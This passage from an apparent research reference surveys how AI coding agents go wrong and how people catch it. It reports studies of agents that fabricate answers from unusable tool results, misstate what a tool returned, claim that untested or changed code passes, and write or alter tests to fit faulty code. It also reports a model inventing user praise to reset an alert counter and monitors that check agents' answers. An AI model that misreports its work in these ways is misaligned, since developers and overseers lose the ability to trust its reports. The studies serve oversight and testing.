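| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PyTorch | 77.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
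| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NumPy | 78.8% | 13.1% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SciPy | 79.1% | 8.6% | 5.0% |

In five of the six rows, the model chose a wrong but real function more often than it invented one. For GPT-5.5 on NumPy, the ratio was more than ten to one. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch. Most of the older models also invented functions more often than they chose wrong real ones when they had to name a PyTorch function from its description alone. Cipollone and colleagues' summary that wrong but valid functions dominate is therefore right for most of these tests, but not all.

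The figures probably overstate the number of harmful mistakes. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the function the original developer used, and libraries often offer several ways to do the same thing. The models also had no tools and no time to reason. An agent could look up the documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that it will do so only if it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An agent has no reason to check a familiar function that runs without an error.

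Stating the library's version in the prompt made no measurable difference to accuracy, but describing the function improved it by 10 to 20 percentage points. This suggests the models learned roughly what each function does but not when it changed.

That matters when a library keeps a function or a way of writing something but changes what it does. For example, pandas, a Python library for data tables, changed the effect of these two lines in its third major version:

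```python
prices = df["price"]
prices.iloc[0] = 0   # pandas 2: also changes df; pandas 3: leaves df alone
```

Code that relied on the old behaviour still runs, but the price in the table `df` doesn't change. A model trained on years of older code could easily write such code for a project that uses the new version.

Ashik and colleagues collected 270 updates to popular Python libraries and asked 11 models, all with training data from before 2024, to write a short program using each new or changed function. When the prompt included the documentation, 93% of the programs used the update at least in part, but only 66% of those ran.

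The researchers then examined the failures that remained under their best prompting method, which also asked the model to reason first and check its work. Of 781 programs that used the update and crashed, 26.6% had wrong parameters. Another 16% relied on behaviour the function does not have, such as returning an object with a particular method. A further 47.9% crashed for reasons unrelated to the update, so wrong parameters account for about half of the update-related crashes.

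These are all crashes, the kind of error Willison considers harmless. Ashik and colleagues counted a program as successful if it ran, so a wrong parameter that the library accepted would have counted as a success. Their study shows that models often get parameters wrong, but not how many of these mistakes go unnoticed.

Tufano and colleagues offer some evidence about what developers notice and when. They examined 914 public commits whose messages seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault, and confirmed 230 of them. They also analysed 299 ChatGPT conversations in which the model appeared to apologise for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. They identified 87 types of problem, distinguishing between functions that do not exist, the wrong choice of function, and wrong parameters.

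| Problem | Commits | Chat exchanges | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent function or attribute | 15 | 47 | 6 |
| Wrong function | 8 | 23 | 5 |
| Wrong parameters | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Invalid fixed value or placeholder | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Inadequate error handling | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The chat column covers problems that came up while the developer was still talking to the model, and the commit column covers problems that had already entered the project's code before someone fixed them. Nonexistent functions turned up mostly in chats, as Willison would predict. Wrong parameters, invalid values and poor error handling turned up more often in commits than in chats, which suggests that they are harder to spot at first.

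The numbers are small, and the two columns come from different developers and tools, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wrong functions do not fit the pattern, since they appear mostly in chats. Developers also miss some invented functions, since 15 commits fixed functions that did not exist. Both columns omit faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed without blaming an AI tool.

Calling the wrong function can mislead a reviewer. In one case, Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the project needed `selectChunks()`. The developer noticed a problem but thought it was a wrong type, and only later realised that the function was wrong.

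### What an invented method says about the rest of the code

Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts that invented methods are the least dangerous errors but argues that a developer who loses confidence in a model after seeing one is reacting sensibly. Whether a function exists is among the easiest facts about a program to check, so a model that gets it wrong will surely get subtler things wrong too.

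Cipollone and colleagues' results partly support him. On the PyTorch task, GPT-4.1 invented functions in 15.6% of its answers and chose real but wrong ones in 20.1%. Both rates were lower for GPT-5.5, at 3.7% and 5.1%. But between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, wrong choices fell from 15.3% to 7.9% while inventions rose from 7.7% to 11.8%. An invented method is therefore a reasonable warning about a model's other work, but it doesn't reliably show how good that work is.

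Coding agents also remove this warning. An agent that runs its code will usually find and replace an invented method before the developer sees the change, which is the benefit Willison describes. But running the code doesn't catch a wrong parameter that the library accepts. The developer therefore receives code with fewer visible mistakes and no sign of how many the agent made.

Willison is right that running code exposes names that do not exist, as long as the code that uses them runs and nothing suppresses the error. His argument does not cover plausible misuse of names that do exist, and he doesn't claim it does. To catch those errors, someone has to check that the program does what it should: that the request stops after five seconds, the order is in the database, and the summary changes when the journal entry does.

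## What do agents do when a tool returns nothing usable?

In the order-saving example, the program reported "ok" after losing the order. A coding agent's tools can mislead it in the same way. A file read may return only half the file, or a badly written database query may find no rows, yet the tool reports success in both cases. Unless the agent notices the problem, it will base its answer on inadequate data.

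### Calls that the harness can reject

Other errors are easier to stop because the call itself is invalid. If a model requests a tool that does not exist, the harness can compare the name with its list of tools and refuse. *ToolRLA* (2026), which describes a way of training tool-using agents, has the harness return a message of this form (the two valid tools are invented):

```
{"error": "unknown_tool", "valid_tools": ["read_file", "run_tests"]}
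```

The model can then choose a real tool at its next step. The same system lists every valid tool in each prompt and trains the model on examples of recovering from calls to invented tools. Such calls fell from about 8% to under 1%, though the model also received further training between the two measurements.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks involving many tools, found that leading models rarely get a tool's name wrong. All the models made calls that failed while the tool was running, but models with more of these errors did not have significantly lower overall success rates. The error messages may have helped the models work out how the tools behave.

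A harness can also check a call's arguments against the parameters the tool declares. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, covers missing, extra and wrongly inferred arguments. A strict harness can reject calls with either of the first two errors. But if a tool takes a weight in kilograms and the model passes on the user's figure in pounds, the call is well formed and the harness accepts it.

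Invented identifiers go through too. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, that received a question about quality problems at the bonding station. It queried the database with this condition:

```sql
WHERE station_id = 'BOND-1'
```

An agent checking quality at a factory's bonding station queried the database with a station ID that didn't exist. The query was valid, so the database returned zero rows instead of an error. The agent reported that quality at the station was excellent, but the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. In a test of 72 tool calls that let the model supply any value, it invented 43% of the identifiers. If the factory tool had accepted only the IDs of real stations, the agent's query would have produced a visible error.

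Sometimes an agent claims a result without having called a tool. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations in tool-based answers, has a category for claims that no available tool could make true, such as having booked a table when the agent has no booking tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of 500 prompts that required an unavailable tool, such as a shell or a database. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating on 26.0% of them and Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out a command and its output as if the command had run. Anyone with the session record can catch this, because the record contains no such call.

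A useless result from a valid call is harder to notice because the record contains a real call, a success status and an answer. Someone has to read the result to find the problem.

### Useless results marked as successes

Sethi and colleagues, the source of the earlier corrupted bank balance example, built a benchmark of 1,024 questions in which every tool result is unusable. Each question asks for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as an account balance or the number of items in stock. The model must call the one tool provided, and repeating the call gives the same bad result. The model therefore can't find the value and should say that the lookup failed.

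A model judge sorted the responses into four groups. If the tool returns `#Zx!!` as the account balance, the groups look like this:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service sent back something unreadable, so I don't have the balance." |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I'm not permitted to look up balances." |
| Hedged answer | "The balance seems to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted." |
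| Fabrication | "The balance is $4,182.30" or "The balance is #Zx!!" |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool is for looking up balances. Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals "dishonest", which describes the answer without implying anything about intent. Their main analysis covers 688 questions. They set aside the other 336, which asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, because refusing them on that ground would have been truthful.

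The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a "deployment" prompt, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, it gave dishonest answers to 97 of the 688 questions, or 14.10%. All but one of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the kind of failure, with 86 questions for each kind:

| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
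| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by `[REDACTED]` | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The model always reported a tool's failure honestly when the tool signalled it, but 18.8% of answers were dishonest when the tool marked a useless result as a success. Redacted and corrupted results led to dishonest answers most often, probably because text filled the place where the value belonged.

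The 45.3% also counts answers like "The balance is [REDACTED]" as fabrications. The published rates do not separate these from made-up figures, so the 45.3% is not a rate of believable invented values. A person would probably notice that something had gone wrong with such an answer, but a program that stored it might not. The models hedged their answer in only one of 5,111 responses.

Sethi and colleagues also ran three other models, for which they report only the change between prompts. The deployment prompt raised the fabrication rate by 17.49 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.33 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.24 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with a neutral prompt that did not mention tool output. They add that absolute rates were higher for the smaller models. Telling the models to rely on their tools seems to have encouraged them to treat whatever came back as the answer, although such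 an instruction normally discourages guessing.

The behaviour also appeared with the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. The dishonesty rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI. The last two figures come from a simpler test procedure and are not directly comparable with the rest. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for the model on what to do if a tool failed.

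### Half the rows and a confident total

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to a developer's computer. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave agents real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, then made one of the tools fail partway through a task. They designed 30 tasks, each with another route to the right answer. The minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. They ran each of four agents 525 times, for a total of 2,100 runs, using nine kinds of fault.

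| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 got almost as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent that solves more tasks is not necessarily safer when it fails.

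"Fabricated" is broader here than in the rest of this reference. It covers any wrong or unsupported value that an agent states as fact, so the rates can include ordinary mistakes that would have happened without a fault.

Fabrication was most common, at 38.3%, when a tool returned partial data. In one case, an agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows. With invented rows, the result might have looked like this:

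```
status: ok
north,12000
south,9500
east,6500
west,4000
```

Kaynar and colleagues call what happens next "silent ingestion":

1. The tool returns half the rows without an error or any note that some are missing.
2. The agent accepts them as the full set. Every row is genuine, so nothing looks wrong.
3. It adds them up correctly and gets $32,000.
4. It reports this as the total revenue across all rows, when the true total is $48,750.

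The arithmetic is right and every number came from the tool. The false part is the claim that the total covers all the rows.

Missing data seems to be most dangerous when the remaining data still yields an answer. In the revenue task, the surviving rows were enough to produce a total. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the response ended before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. This may explain why cut-off responses caused the least dishonesty of any unsignalled failure in their test.

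The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For example, a tool cannot drop half the rows from a result that has only one row.

Agents in this study sometimes fabricated even after an explicit error, unlike those in Sethi and colleagues' test. Fabrication occurred in 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied access to a file and in 14.7% of runs with a timeout. The tasks in this study had several steps and other possible sources of data, which gave agents more chances to go wrong after seeing the error. Two of the four agents also used Llama 3.1 models from 2024.

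### Did the agents try again?

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents were less likely to invent an answer after repeated attempts had failed. For faults that retrying could not fix, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it at most once. The agents that retried three or more times admitted failure in 82.2% of runs.

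The higher fabrication rate in the low-retry group does not show that retrying reduces fabrication. Partial data never looks like a failed call, so most runs with partial data fall in that group and raise its rate. When a tool refused access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

How often agents repeated the faulty call, whether or not it looked like a failure, is better evidence of silent ingestion. Across 609 runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554, or 91%. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would have returned the same damaged data, but the agents mostly did not suspect that the data was damaged.

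Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the result affected how often agents fabricated by changing only what the tool returned, with the same task and point of failure. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit message that the data was unavailable. Between partial data and the explicit message, the rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for the smallest Llama model.

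Reasoning before each action also helped. When the researchers made the agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. An agent that writes "this result looks incomplete" has a chance to stop before using it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that strengthening a model's reasoning increases tool hallucination, but it tests for a different failure, in which a model invents a tool when the only one available is irrelevant. Its judge also counts answering without a tool as a hallucination.

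### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues' most effective remedy is an instruction that makes the model declare whether the lookup worked before it answers. For the corrupted balance, a good response would begin like this:

```
retrieval_status: FAILED
The account service returned an unreadable value.
```

Adding this instruction to the deployment prompt reduced dishonest answers from 97 of the 688 questions (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). It fixed 92 answers and made one worse. Two other instructions told the model to verify the tool result but gave it no failure status to report. With those, 4.51% and 6.54% of answers were dishonest.

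Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. They may well be right, but their instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. This list closely matches the failures in the benchmark, so it may have produced part of the improvement. The final test does not rule this out, because it used new subject areas but the same eight kinds of failure.

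The remedy worked less well with the frameworks' own prompts. Dishonesty fell from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI. Sethi and colleagues measured CrewAI on half the subject areas.

Ordinary software can read the status line and stop a failed lookup from going further. When the model declared a failure, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. When it left out the status line, nearly half of its answers contained fabrications, so software should treat a missing line as a failure too. The model can still follow a correct `FAILED` with a false explanation, such as an invented permission rule.

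Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test can't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. A status line also depends on the model recognising the problem. In the revenue example, an agent that mistook the four rows for the complete set would write `OK`.

### Checking the answer in code

Kaynar and colleagues instead added a monitor that compares the agent's answer with its tool results. If the agent reports a total, count or average, code recalculates it from the rows the tools returned and rejects the answer if the two values differ. Code also rejects an answer if none of its main figures appears in the tool results. An agent that invented a revenue of $51,200 would fail these checks and could then revise its answer once.

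The monitor combines code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviews each step after an error has appeared and can send the agent advice. The model also checks whether the final answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked. The table compares the full monitor with a version that uses only code for the final check, and with a simple prompt telling the agent to report when data is unavailable and never to fabricate.

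| | No remedy | Honesty prompt | Monitor, final check in code only | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated, partial data | 38.3% | 40% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication by more than a third, but it needed an average of 6.4 calls to a model stronger than any of the agents, while the agents' own runs averaged 11 steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced fabrication by 6.9 percentage points but also reduced correct answers by 5.7 points. The monitor sometimes rejected a correct result because its recalculation was based on a misreading of the task, for example when a total had to be converted into another unit.

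An earlier version simply asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the final check into code.

None of these remedies does much about partial data. In 224 of the 324 runs with that fault, the full monitor never intervened, because it activates only after an error and those runs had none. The code would also accept the $32,000 total, since the four rows add up to that amount. It rejects an answer only if none of the answer's main figures appears in the tool results, so an answer that mixes real and invented figures can pass.

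### Turning a silent failure into an error

Catching missing rows requires information from outside the tool result, such as how many rows there should be. A tool can make that comparison before the agent sees anything:

```python
def read_sales(path, expected_rows):
    rows = load_csv(path)
    if len(rows) != expected_rows:
        return {"status": "error",
                "message": f"got {len(rows)} of {expected_rows} rows"}
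    return {"status": "ok", "data": rows}
```

Sethi and colleagues propose this function as future work. It would turn an unsignalled failure into a signalled one, and Kaynar and colleagues' experiment with different tool results suggests that this would help. Replacing partial data with an explicit message that the data was unavailable cut fabrication by more than half and raised correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%. The improvement in correct answers probably depends on the agent having another source, as it did in those tasks.

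The expected count has to come from an independent source, such as a separate database query or a number stored with the file. If the same faulty read supplies both the rows and the count, they will agree. A developer also has to anticipate each kind of failure, whereas a status line relies on the model's general judgement.

### How far this applies to coding

Sethi and colleagues used questions that resemble customer service more than programming. Kaynar and colleagues used tools much closer to a coding agent's, but graded a final answer rather than a change to a program. Both teams also caused failures on purpose, so their rates describe what happens after a failure, not how often one occurs in everyday coding.

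Coding agents have some advantages. Compilers and test runners usually report failure clearly, with an error message and a non-zero exit status, the number a command returns when it finishes. An agent can also run its code, which may reveal that it misunderstood a file. But agents often shorten long output to save space, and this can remove the signal:

```
$ npm test | head -n 2
✓ login succeeds
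✓ logout succeeds
$ echo $?
0
```

In this invented example, `head` keeps only the first two lines, so any failed test further down is missing. The final `0` means success, but by default the shell reports the status of the last command in the chain, which is `head`, not the tests. The agent sees only two passing tests and a success status, much as the agent in the revenue example received only half the data. In Yang and colleagues' "All clean" case, an agent likewise filtered a code checker's output before reporting on it.

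An agent can also misreport a result that it received in full. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model answered correctly but said the tool had returned 491. In debugging, a false report like this could hide the fault the developer was looking for.

Anthropic traced the computation inside the model and found that it had already computed 491 while reading the question. The model gave that earlier result instead of the tool's, which suggests a mix-up rather than a plan to deceive. But after it wrote 491, internal features associated with deception became active, and Anthropic concludes that the model then recognised its statement as misleading.

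More recent models seem to do this less. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier user messages significantly less than its predecessors. The result comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions scored by another model. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary work.

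The company's monitoring of its internal use still found rare cases of invented input. In one case, someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive unanswered alerts. The model claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

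## When does a passing test fail to show that the code works?

Coding agents usually support their reports with a test result. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents small programming tasks, and in 440 of 504 steps the agent said its tests passed. Such a statement can mislead in four ways.

| What happened | What the session record contains | What can expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
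| The agent never ran the tests and invented the result | No test run | Searching the record, or running the tests |
| The agent ran the tests, then changed the code again | A pass, followed by more edits | Running the tests on the final version |
| The tests passed but cover too little | A genuine pass | Tests with other inputs or with real services |
| The agent wrote or altered the tests to fit faulty code | A genuine pass | A test based on the requirement instead of the code |

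Weak tests and tests written to match the code are harder to notice than invented or outdated test runs, because the tests do pass and the agent may report that accurately.

### Runs that never took place

In 2025, the nonprofit research company Transluce investigated the reasoning model o3 and found that it had a strong tendency to hallucinate, especially when writing code, and that it defended its invented outputs when users questioned them, Futurism reported. In an early example of an invented run, o3 claimed to have done computations on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results across, which was impossible because a language model has no laptop.

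Today's coding agents can run tests, which gives them less reason to invent a result. Dhuri could read the individual tool calls of two of the agents he studied, Claude Code and Codex. In all 288 of their steps, the agent ran the test suite before its final message. This is good evidence that invented test runs are now uncommon in simple projects, but it doesn't show whether the agents described those runs fairly. The main program file in each project had at most 123 lines, and agents may behave differently where tests take an hour or need a complicated set-up.

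### Runs on an earlier version

A run can also be real but out of date, as in this invented record:

```
14:02  npm test               48 passed
14:05  edit src/session.ts
14:07  report: "All 48 tests pass."
```

The 48 tests passed on the code as it stood at 14:02. Dhuri's count would include this session because it counts any session with a test run before the final message, even if more edits followed the run.

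In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. Of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, 42 ended in a final report, and in 23 of those reports the coding agent claimed that the work was complete. The session record contradicted six of these claims. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

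Four reports out of 42 is about one in ten. None of the 19 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

In a separate set of tasks, agents improved an existing program over several rounds. GPT-5.5's final report described file-writing safeguards that were missing from the delivered version. The safeguards came from a later round that scored worse. The benchmark automatically delivers the best-scoring round, so the agent may have been describing its latest work.

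Ordinary software can catch outdated test results without judging the code. It only has to compare the files present at the last test run with the files the agent delivers, and require a new run if they differ.

### Two passing tests and a wrong cent

When the tests have run on the final code, whether a pass shows that the code works depends on what they check. In this invented example, a shop adds 5% tax to each price, and the tax rule requires rounding half a cent up. All amounts are in cents.

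```python
def total(cents):
    return cents + round(cents * 5 / 100)

def checkout(cents, payments):
    payments.charge(total(cents))
```

The tax on $2.50 is 12.5 cents, so the customer should pay 263 cents. But Python's `round` rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, which makes the tax 12 cents and the total 262. The function undercharges by one cent for one price in 40 and is correct for all the others.

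Suppose the agent runs `total(250)`, gets 262 and puts that number in a test. It then writes a second test that replaces the payment service with a mock:

```python
def test_total():
    assert total(250) == 262          # copied from the function's output

def test_checkout():
    payments = Mock()
    checkout(250, payments)
    payments.charge.assert_called_once()
```

Both tests pass. `test_total` compares the function with its own earlier output, so it can detect a later change but not the existing fault. `test_checkout` shows only that the code called `charge` once. The mock accepts any amount, and even a call that the real service would reject, perhaps because the currency is missing. Using the payment company's own test system would expose a missing currency, but probably not the wrong cent, since the company doesn't know how the shop calculates tax.

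A test based on the tax rule exposes the fault:

```python
def test_half_cent_rounds_up():
    assert total(250) == 263          # tax of 12.5 cents rounds up to 13
```

This test correctly fails because its expected value comes from the rule and the price produces exactly half a cent. A test at $10.00 would pass, even with an expected value taken from the rule, because the tax there is exactly 50 cents.

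The circular test also makes the bug harder to fix. When someone corrects the rounding, `test_total` fails, and an agent told to keep the existing tests passing may reintroduce the bug.

### How often weak tests accept wrong code

The best measurements come from benchmarks, because many agents attempt the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from Python projects. It grades an agent's patch (its proposed change) by running tests from the pull request in which the project's developers fixed the issue. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not to distinguish every correct solution from every incorrect one.

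According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), running only some of a project's tests noticeably inflates agents' scores, and even patches that pass all the developers' tests can be wrong. Vague issue descriptions contribute to such errors because an agent may implement something its users did not want.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for the same 500 issues. They ran these tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

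One issue concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program through an environment variable. These variables accept only text, so the developers' fix converts the password with `str()`. The original test tried only the password `'secret'`, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. They failed when a test used a number as the password. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords, so some developers would say these patches lack a safeguard, not that they are wrong.

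Most of the errors seem to have been more basic. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

The 19.8% rejection rate depends on whether the new tests are fair. The researchers found that their tests for 53 issues rejected valid alternative solutions, and they corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 issues reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. UTBoost, an earlier tool for strengthening the same benchmark, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, so the measured error rate depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

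Maintainers judge a change by more than whether it passes the tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

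That conclusion already accounts for how strict the reviewers were, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had merged. Some of the rejected half failed to fix the issue or damaged other code, while maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't check. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

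Mocks are one source of weak tests. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other contributors. When agents changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for other contributors.

Hora and Robbes point out that a test with a mock gives assurance only if the mock behaves like the real component, and it can stop doing so as the real code changes. They identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock" and "fake" in the names that tests use, and did not judge whether each mock was sensible, so their figures do not show that the agents' mocks were excessive. Agents may also make larger commits, which are more likely to include a mock.

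### When the agent's tests share its mistake

A test can be circular even if nobody copies a value, as in the earlier login example, where the code and the test shared a mistake. Dhuri saw the same thing after he gave the agents a page of coding rules. Under one rule, operations that a program might retry, such as payments, had to require an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no further effect. Codex required a key even for operations where the task had not asked for one. Its own tests sent the key and passed. Dhuri's tests, which the agents could not see, followed the task description and sent no key, so most of them failed.

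With the rules page, Codex reported in 11 of its 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its end-of-task score on the hidden tests averaged 67.7% with the page and 99.0% without it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

The 11 steps come from only four projects, because each task had three steps and the later ones inherited the problem. Codex's reading was also defensible, since the instructions on the page were to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex stated in one of the reports that requests now needed a key. Someone who knew what the task required could have caught the problem from that statement, but not from "All 17 tests pass."

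Agents can also alter existing tests. Dhuri's automatic screen for changes that might weaken them flagged 45 of the 504 steps, about 9%. A flag does not prove tampering, because a task that changes what software does can make an old test obsolete. The agent's version of the tests did not pass in any step where the project's original tests failed.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured in *SWEPatchTest* how well agents' tests separate correct from incorrect solutions. They had agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran each set of tests on other agents' patches, an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect per issue. The table gives results for three of the strongest models.

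| Tests written by | Failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is the share of issues on which the tests both distinguished the faulty code from the developers' fix and judged every patch correctly. That standard is severe because each issue had more than 130 patches and the researchers had removed issues that most models found easy. The rejection rates matter more to somebody deciding whether to trust a pass. On average, these tests accepted between 11% and 16% of the incorrect patches. They probably miss more in the agent's own code, because the tests and the code can contain the same mistakes.

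The tests also rejected a third to a half of the correct patches. A test that always fails would reject every incorrect patch, so a high rejection rate for incorrect patches means little unless the tests also accept most correct ones.

Some of these apparent mistakes are disputes about what the issue required. For example, one issue concerned a setting in the web server Caddy that lists network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored it. Its test also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests do not require. The issue mentioned neither the order nor empty lists.

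### Hidden tests, planted faults and reruns

Hidden tests prevent an agent from fitting its code to the checks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues let coding agents try their work on two example cases per task and held back six others. Eleven of the programs built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases. One program recognised requests by phrases from its two examples and failed all six held-out cases. Part of the drop occurred because the held-out cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out, but the agents had all of those requirements in writing.

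Asking the agents to write more test cases helped much less. On PDF translation, the average held-out score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between attempts. On converting documents into slides, it rose from 29.6 to 31.2.

Tests hidden from the agent can still be weak or debatable. Yu and colleagues had to strengthen the hidden tests that grade SWE-bench patches, and Dhuri acknowledges that his tests reflect his own interpretation of each task. Most projects have no hidden tests unless someone other than the agent writes them.

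**Mutation testing** checks the tests themselves. A tool plants a small fault in the code and runs the tests, and if they still pass, they are too weak to notice it. In the shop example, it might remove the tax from the payment:

```python
payments.charge(cents)     # planted fault: was total(cents)
```

Both of the agent's tests still pass, which reveals that neither checks the amount the customer pays.

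Checking tests against deliberately wrong code finds weaknesses that code coverage misses. Coverage measures which lines the tests execute, but a test can execute a line without checking its result. When Yu and colleagues added tests to reach lines that their first set had missed, the number of issues on which they caught at least one bad patch rose only from 190 to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong versions of each fix and added tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251.

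The method starts from a known correct fix, which a developer with a new task does not have. Ordinary mutation testing needs only the code and its tests, but it can't show whether an expected value is right. If the mutation tool changed the tax rate from 5% to 6%, `test_total` would fail and the planted fault would count as caught, even though the test's expected value of 262 is wrong.

In an **independent rerun**, a separate system runs the tests on a clean copy of the version the agent delivered. Nobody then has to rely on the agent's report of its test runs, so an invented or outdated result can't hide a failing test. Continuous integration already does this for pull requests, but not for a script that someone runs straight from an agent's session.

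A rerun is more useful if it includes the tests as they stood before the agent began, because the agent may have changed them. Any original test that now fails needs an explanation, which may be that the task changed what the software should do. Rerunning the agent's own tests in the shop example would prove nothing new, since `total(250)` returns 262 every time.

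## How accurate are agents' reports of their own work?

Independently rerunning the tests shows whether the delivered code passes them. It doesn't check the other claims agents usually make in their reports, such as that a fix works, that the agent read every file, or that the new version is live. Developers often read only the report before accepting the work.

Agents' reports cover very little of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with session records from 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. It is reasonable for a report to leave out most actions, but with so little detail, a reader can rarely tell how the agent reached its conclusions.

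Reading the code instead of relying on the agent's report takes time. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

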